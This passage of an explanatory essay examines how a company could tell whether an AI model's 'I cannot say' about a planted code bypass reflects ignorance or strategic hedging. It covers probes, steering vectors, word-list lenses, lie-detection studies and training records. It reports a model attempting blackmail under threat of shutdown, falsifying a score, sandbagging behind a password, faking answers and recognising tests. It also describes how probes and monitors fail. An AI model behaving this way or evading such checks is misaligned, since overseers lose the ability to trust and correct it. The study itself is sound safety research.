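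Training sets the probe's weights using examples with known answers. The company could use the 100 programs from its coin-toss test. It would record the activations while the model reads each program, train the probe on 60 programs and test it on the other 40. If the probe classifies 36 of the 40 correctly, luck is a very unlikely explanation, because random guessing would do that well about once in 10 million tries. The probe has to be tested on programs it wasn't trained on because it could fit the training examples without learning anything general. One layer of a small model such as Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 activations, and a probe with that many weights can fit almost any labels on 60 examples, including random ones.

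The probe may also score well on the test by recognizing the planted bypasses from the code itself, which the activations also represent. For example, the planting tool might always use the same variable name. The company can check this by training a second probe on the network's first layer, where the activations represent little more than the words of the program. If that probe does equally well, surface features of the code are enough to identify the bypasses.

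A probe may also fail on material unlike its training examples. In *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained probes on simple pairs of honest and dishonest statements and tested them on role-play. Earlier researchers had scored 0.964 on this task (0.5 is chance) with a large open model. Using the most similar setup with Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5, the team scored 0.696. Reading only the last word of each reply raised the score to 0.816, but the probes did poorly on a model that lied about its own goals, and the team gave up on the method. The company's probe would face the same difficulty if the real bypass differed from the planted ones.

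The probe's probability is also easy to mistake for the model's own confidence, which could be much lower even when the probe gives a 97% chance of a bypass.

### Whether the model uses what it encodes

Gurnee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that a probe may recover information that a model encodes but doesn't use. Researchers can check for this by adding a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's activations and seeing whether its replies change. If using the probe's weights as the steering vector makes the model treat clean programs as if they had a bypass, the probe has at least found something that affects the model's behavior.

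But many different steering vectors can have the same effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, prove this for small changes. Suppose a layer has two activations, a and b, and the reply depends only on their sum. Adding 1 to a then has the same effect as adding 1 to b, or as adding 2 to a and subtracting 1 from b. In general, let v be a steering vector and let J be a table showing how much each output changes when each activation changes slightly. Steering changes the outputs by Jv. If v₀ is a change with no effect, so that Jv₀ = 0, then

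J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv.

Any multiple of v₀ can take its place, so infinitely many vectors steer the model the same way. The proof assumes that such a v₀ exists. In the example, v₀ adds 1 to a and subtracts 1 from b.

Steering along two different directions can have the same effect on a model's reply even when probes of those directions give different readings. Suppose activation a is 3 and activation b is −3, and adding 1 to either changes the reply in the same way. A probe that reads a and a probe that reads b would return opposite values, so one might indicate a bypass and the other none. A successful steering experiment therefore doesn't confirm what the probe reads.

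In experiments, Venkatesh and Kurapath steered Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B toward five traits, including formality and truthfulness, and then added a random direction at right angles to each steering vector. Classifier scores for the text generated with and without the addition differed by an average of only 0.12 standard deviations for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen. These results are weaker evidence than the proof, because the models' outputs did change. The random addition shifted the raw scores for the next word about as much as the steering did in Qwen, and 54% to 84% as much in Llama. In one test of truthfulness, the classifier scores also differed by about 0.7 standard deviations, which Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute to noisy measurement. The experiments therefore show that many directions can have similar effects on a trait, but not that those directions are interchangeable.

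### Words that a model is ready to say

Gurnee and colleagues developed a way to read activations without labeled examples. For each word in a model's vocabulary, their "Jacobian lens" estimates how much a small change in the activations would raise the model's tendency to output that word, now or later in the text. They average this estimate over 1,000 texts so that it reflects a general tendency instead of one particular context. The lens can then turn the activations at any point into a ranked list of words, which can include words the model never outputs.

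In one test, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to copy a sentence about a painting while silently working out 3² − 2. The copied sentence didn't mention the calculation, but "nine" appeared in the lists from the middle layers and "seven" in those from later layers. In another example, the lists showed that the model had noticed a bug in code it was reading, which is close to what the company wants to know.

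The words also affect what the model reports. When Gurnee and colleagues asked it to think of a sport, "soccer" ranked high before the model answered. They swapped the part of the activations that represented soccer with the part for rugby, and the model named rugby. Across many categories, such swaps put the new word among the model's five most probable replies in 88% of trials.

They then split each concept's full representation into the part these word directions capture and the rest. Swapping the first part succeeded in 59% of trials, while swapping the rest succeeded in only 5%, although the rest made up about 93% of the representation. Much of what a network encodes about a concept therefore seems to have little effect on what it can report. In a related experiment, the model continued a story correctly in the past tense, but "past" appeared in the lists only when someone asked about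 the tense.

This makes step 2 harder. A model might encode the bypass in a form that helps it predict the next line of code but that it can't put into words. "I cannot say" would then be an honest reply, even though a probe would find the answer.

The lists show which concepts are present but not how they fit together, so "bypass" and "login" could both appear whether the model thinks the login routine has a bypass or thinks it has none. The question also mentions a bypass, and mentioning a concept can bring it into the lists almost as strongly as an instruction to think about it, so the company would need to ask the same question about clean programs and compare the lists. Some lists also make no sense to a human reader.

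### How Anthropic established what its models knew

To compare methods of detecting lies, Wang and colleagues needed statements that a model knew were false. They used five settings and argued separately for each that the model knew the truth.

| Setting | What the model does | Evidence that it knows the truth | Possible doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm pressure | Answers two-option questions wrongly when the user seems to intend harm | Answers correctly at least 75% of the time when the question is neutral | A model guessing at random would get at least 15 of 20 samples right about 2% of the time |
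| Role pressure | Makes false claims in an assigned role, such as campaign staffer | Answers truthfully without the pressure | Little, as the team included this as an easy case |
| Secret instruction | Denies knowing about an encoded instruction | Follows the instruction | Little, because the instruction varies |
| Password lock | Solves math problems wrongly without a password | Answers correctly at least 75% of the time with it | It may believe its wrong solutions or have no settled belief |
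| Hidden goal | Denies that it tries to please the models that score it | Sometimes hints at the goal when someone writes the start of its reply | It is unclear how well a model knows its own goals |

The team also quoted the password-locked model's solutions back to it, still without the password, and it distinguished correct solutions from wrong ones with a score of 0.87. When they let it write the user's next message, that message pointed out an error after 77% of the wrong solutions, but also after 40% of the correct ones.

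In all five settings, the evidence of knowledge came from the model's behavior in some situation. A model that hedges about bypasses in every situation provides no such evidence. Wang and colleagues count a false statement as a genuine error if the model consistently behaves, across many contexts, as though it believed the statement. By the same standard, a model that imitated ignorance perfectly would count as ignorant. The standard is practical for choosing test cases, but it can't show what such a model knows.

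The best detectors were simple. Asking the model whether a quoted transcript contained falsehoods gave an average score of 0.82, and training the model on unrelated examples of honesty and adding a prompt that encouraged honesty raised this to 0.88. A detector based on internals did even better in one setting. It used a pattern in Haiku 3.5 that marked the correct option in multiple-choice questions, and it made no mistakes under harm pressure. Internals may therefore be very informative when an overseer knows exactly what to look for.

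None of the settings tests an ordinary hedge such as "I cannot say." That hedge is a statement about what the model itself knows, so the hidden-goal setting is probably the closest comparison. Honesty and detection scores were much lower in that setting than in the others.

### What causes the hedge

Some probes are designed to detect dishonesty instead of a particular answer. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) examines models that respond to dangerous requests with fake instructions that sound harmful but don't work. The researchers trained probes on activations from models told to present the same true fact either honestly or dishonestly.

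They tested the probes on grade-school math problems rewritten around harmful topics, where they could check the answers. They told each model to give deliberately flawed answers to harmful questions, and counted a wrong answer as dishonest only if the model had solved a harmless version of the problem. They scored the probes from 0 to 100, combining the share of dishonest answers a probe flags with the share of flagged answers that are dishonest. Scores at each model's best layer averaged 49 across eight models, ranging from 8 for the smallest model to 96 for QwQ-32B. On open-ended harmful requests, probes for three larger models flagged over 99% of the faked answers and fewer than 5% of answers to ordinary requests.

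Steering along the probe's direction could reduce the share of dishonest math answers to 5% or raise it to 96%, which suggests the probe had found something connected to the cause of the lying. But in most of these tests, the models deceived because of an instruction and gave wrong answers instead of hedging. A probe might also react to something that merely accompanies dishonesty, as probes did to a harmless model's double negatives in the auditing game.

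The word lists can sometimes suggest a motive. The list included "manipulation" while Claude Opus 4.6 was falsifying a performance score, and "secret" when it silently replaced a tool's wrong result. For the password question, words such as "restricted" or "hide" would be suspicious. But a conflict between a model's internals and its reply doesn't always mean the model has a plan. Gurnee and colleagues wrote the start of Sonnet 4.5's replies so that the model chose options it had previously rejected. "BUT" then appeared prominently in the lists, yet in 88% of cases the model went on to argue for the option. A model with trained-in hedging might similarly represent its hedge as false and produce it anyway.

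Finding a motive doesn't show that it causes the hedge, so the company would have to remove the motive and ask again. Gurnee and colleagues did something similar in a test where Sonnet 4.5, working as an email assistant, learned that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. The lists included "leverage", but also "fake" and "fictional". The team removed the directions for words like "fake" and "fictional", which reflected the model's recognition that the situation was artificial. The model then called the scenario a test in 3% of runs instead of 71%, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs instead of none. If the removal had made no difference and the runs were independent, all 13 attempts would have fallen in the altered group only about once in 10,000 times. The altered model still usually refused on ethical grounds, so recognizing the test was only one reason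 for its good behavior.

The company could remove the directions for words about restriction and see whether the model then named a bypass. If the model still hedged, the company would learn little, since the motive might be encoded elsewhere. Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that all strategic thinking involves these word directions, and they suggest that well-practiced misbehavior might not involve them.

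### Written reasoning as evidence

Written reasoning is part of the transcript, so it helps only if a strategic model writes down its plan. In the math tests, a monitor based on GPT-5 read each model's reasoning and answer and scored an average of 47, close to the probes' 49. According to *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs*, this suggests that the models stated their intention to deceive in their reasoning. The probes also covered the reasoning, and they stopped working on models whose written reasoning was unfaithful. So when a probe and a monitor agree, both may be relying on the same text.

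In the Anthropic study, a lie detector scored only slightly higher when given the model's reasoning. Its score rose from 0.95 to 0.96 under role pressure, from 0.80 to 0.84 for secret instructions, and from 0.64 to 0.66 for the password lock.

As of late 2026, it is reasonable to take incriminating written reasoning seriously and to conclude little from reasoning that looks innocent. A model that can work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence can probably also decide to hedge without writing anything about it, because saying "I cannot say" takes little planning. A complicated plan would be harder to leave out of the written reasoning. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the most active word directions in Sonnet 4.5, its accuracy on questions requiring several silent steps fell to near zero, but it did much better on math problems when it could write out its steps.

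### What training history can show

Two models with the same policy may also have learned from different texts or received different rewards. Suppose the company asks about a flaw in a published encryption library, and the model hedges. A search of its training data finds 400 documents that describe the flaw. If the model correctly answers 95% of questions about other facts that appear this often, it probably knows about the flaw too. If the search finds nothing and would have caught paraphrases and translations, the model can't have memorized the flaw.

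Training records are much weaker evidence about an answer the model worked out itself. No training document describes the bypass in the company's private program, so the records can show only how good the model was at similar work. If an earlier version found 60% of planted bypasses of similar difficulty, the company might assume this model has a 60% chance of finding a real one. But that estimate comes from a behavioral test, and the earlier version may already have been withholding answers.

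Earlier versions of the model can also show when the hedging began. If the model answered most security questions until a round of training that rewarded cautious replies, then hedged on nearly all of them, a trained habit is a natural explanation. If the hedging rose without any such reward, just after the model had read that the company restricts skilled models, strategy becomes more plausible. But the first pattern doesn't rule out strategy, because the same reward would give a model that seeks reward a reason to hedge.

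Gurnee and colleagues compared four saved versions of a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. The first had received no special training, the second had learned from artificial documents describing ways to cheat, the third had then practiced programming for rewards, and the fourth had then received safety training. The team gave each version 40 ordinary programming requests and examined the start of its replies. Words such as "fake" and "secretly" were almost absent from the first version's lists but already common in the second's. They became more common after the practice and somewhat less common after the safety training. The change had therefore begun with the documents, before training rewarded any cheating, and nobody could have discovered this by studying only the final version.

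In some cases, training history can at least partly settle whether a model's hedging is honest or strategic. Suppose models A and B have the same policy and both answer every security question with "I cannot say". The developer removed all text about security from model A's training data, and none of model A's earlier versions could find a planted bypass. The developer trained model B on the full data, an earlier version of it classified 90 of the 100 test programs correctly, and a final round of training rewarded hedging about security.

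The company doesn't know which of the two it has, and it starts out 10% confident that its model is informed. It judges that 60% of informed models would have a history like model B's, compared with 3% of ignorant ones, since the final round could also have destroyed the skill. If the records match model B's, the company's confidence should rise to

(0.10 × 0.60) / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.03) = 0.69.

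No amount of questioning could have moved it from 10%. The reward in the records also makes a habit more likely than a plan.

Training history can't always show why a model hedges. Suppose a developer trains models C and D on the same data with the same rewards for hedging, and they differ only in the random numbers that set their initial weights. C learns to hedge by reflex, and D learns to hedge because it expects a reward. If their policies are identical, a tester can't tell them apart from their replies. The training records don't help either, because nobody can predict this difference from the initial random numbers. The proof for identical policies therefore also applies to a tester who has the records, since the records are equally probable for both models. To tell C and D apart, the developer would have to examine their activations or modify the models.

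Training history is useful only if the company can trust the records, which usually come from the developer. A developer that had planted a backdoor, perhaps one that no feasible test can find, could omit the relevant documents. A developer could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the training data in advance to show that nobody altered the data later, but this wouldn't prove that it trained the model only on that data. An honest developer's records can also mislead. If human raters preferred cautious replies without being told to, that preference wouldn't appear in the written instructions, and the company would need the ratings themselves.

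### Whether the evidence has to be behavioral

The company may also have to convince others, such as the model's developer or a regulator. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that evidence from internals alone is unlikely to do this. Its example is a method that reads from a model's internals that some action would have terrible consequences, probably not by accident, though no human can understand how. The essay argues that even strong theoretical and experimental support for the method would not persuade people to take costly steps such as withdrawing the model. The evidence would have to rest at least partly on behavior that many people could understand.

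This prediction about people seems plausible, though evidence can be sound without persuading them. If correct, it is a problem for anyone who suspects a model whose replies match honest ignorance, because those replies contain nothing incriminating. One reader of the essay replied that researchers should learn to explain their readings well enough for others to see why a suspicious one is alarming. That might help, but a regulator would still have to trust a chain of three uncertain steps.

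Redwood Research also gives the best reply, which is that internals can direct people to behavioral evidence they would otherwise miss and help them interpret suspicious behavior. People who already accept the evidence can also take more precautions. But Redwood also warns against searching too hard, because with enough effort someone might make any model look bad.

In the blackmail experiment, the word lists led the team to behavior that the unaltered model never showed in 180 runs, but a skeptic could say that the alteration produced it. It would be more persuasive to use the finding to build a scenario that the model doesn't recognize as a test, and observe the unaltered model in it.

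For the password program, internals can help people find the relevant code, as the noisy copies' answers could. Suppose the lists contain "backdoor" only while the model reads one function. If someone reads that function and finds the bypass, the company can show it to anyone without asking them to trust the lens. Finding it also supports step 1, though it doesn't explain why the model hedged.

How much the company needs to convince others depends on what it wants to do. It can decide on its own to pay for the $20,000 recovery attempt, which was worthwhile at any confidence above 4%. If it wants the developer to withdraw the model, a suspicious reading probably won't be enough unless the developer has already agreed to act on one. Redwood Research suggests making commitments of this kind, possibly in a binding contract between people who are more worried about such models and those who are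 less worried.
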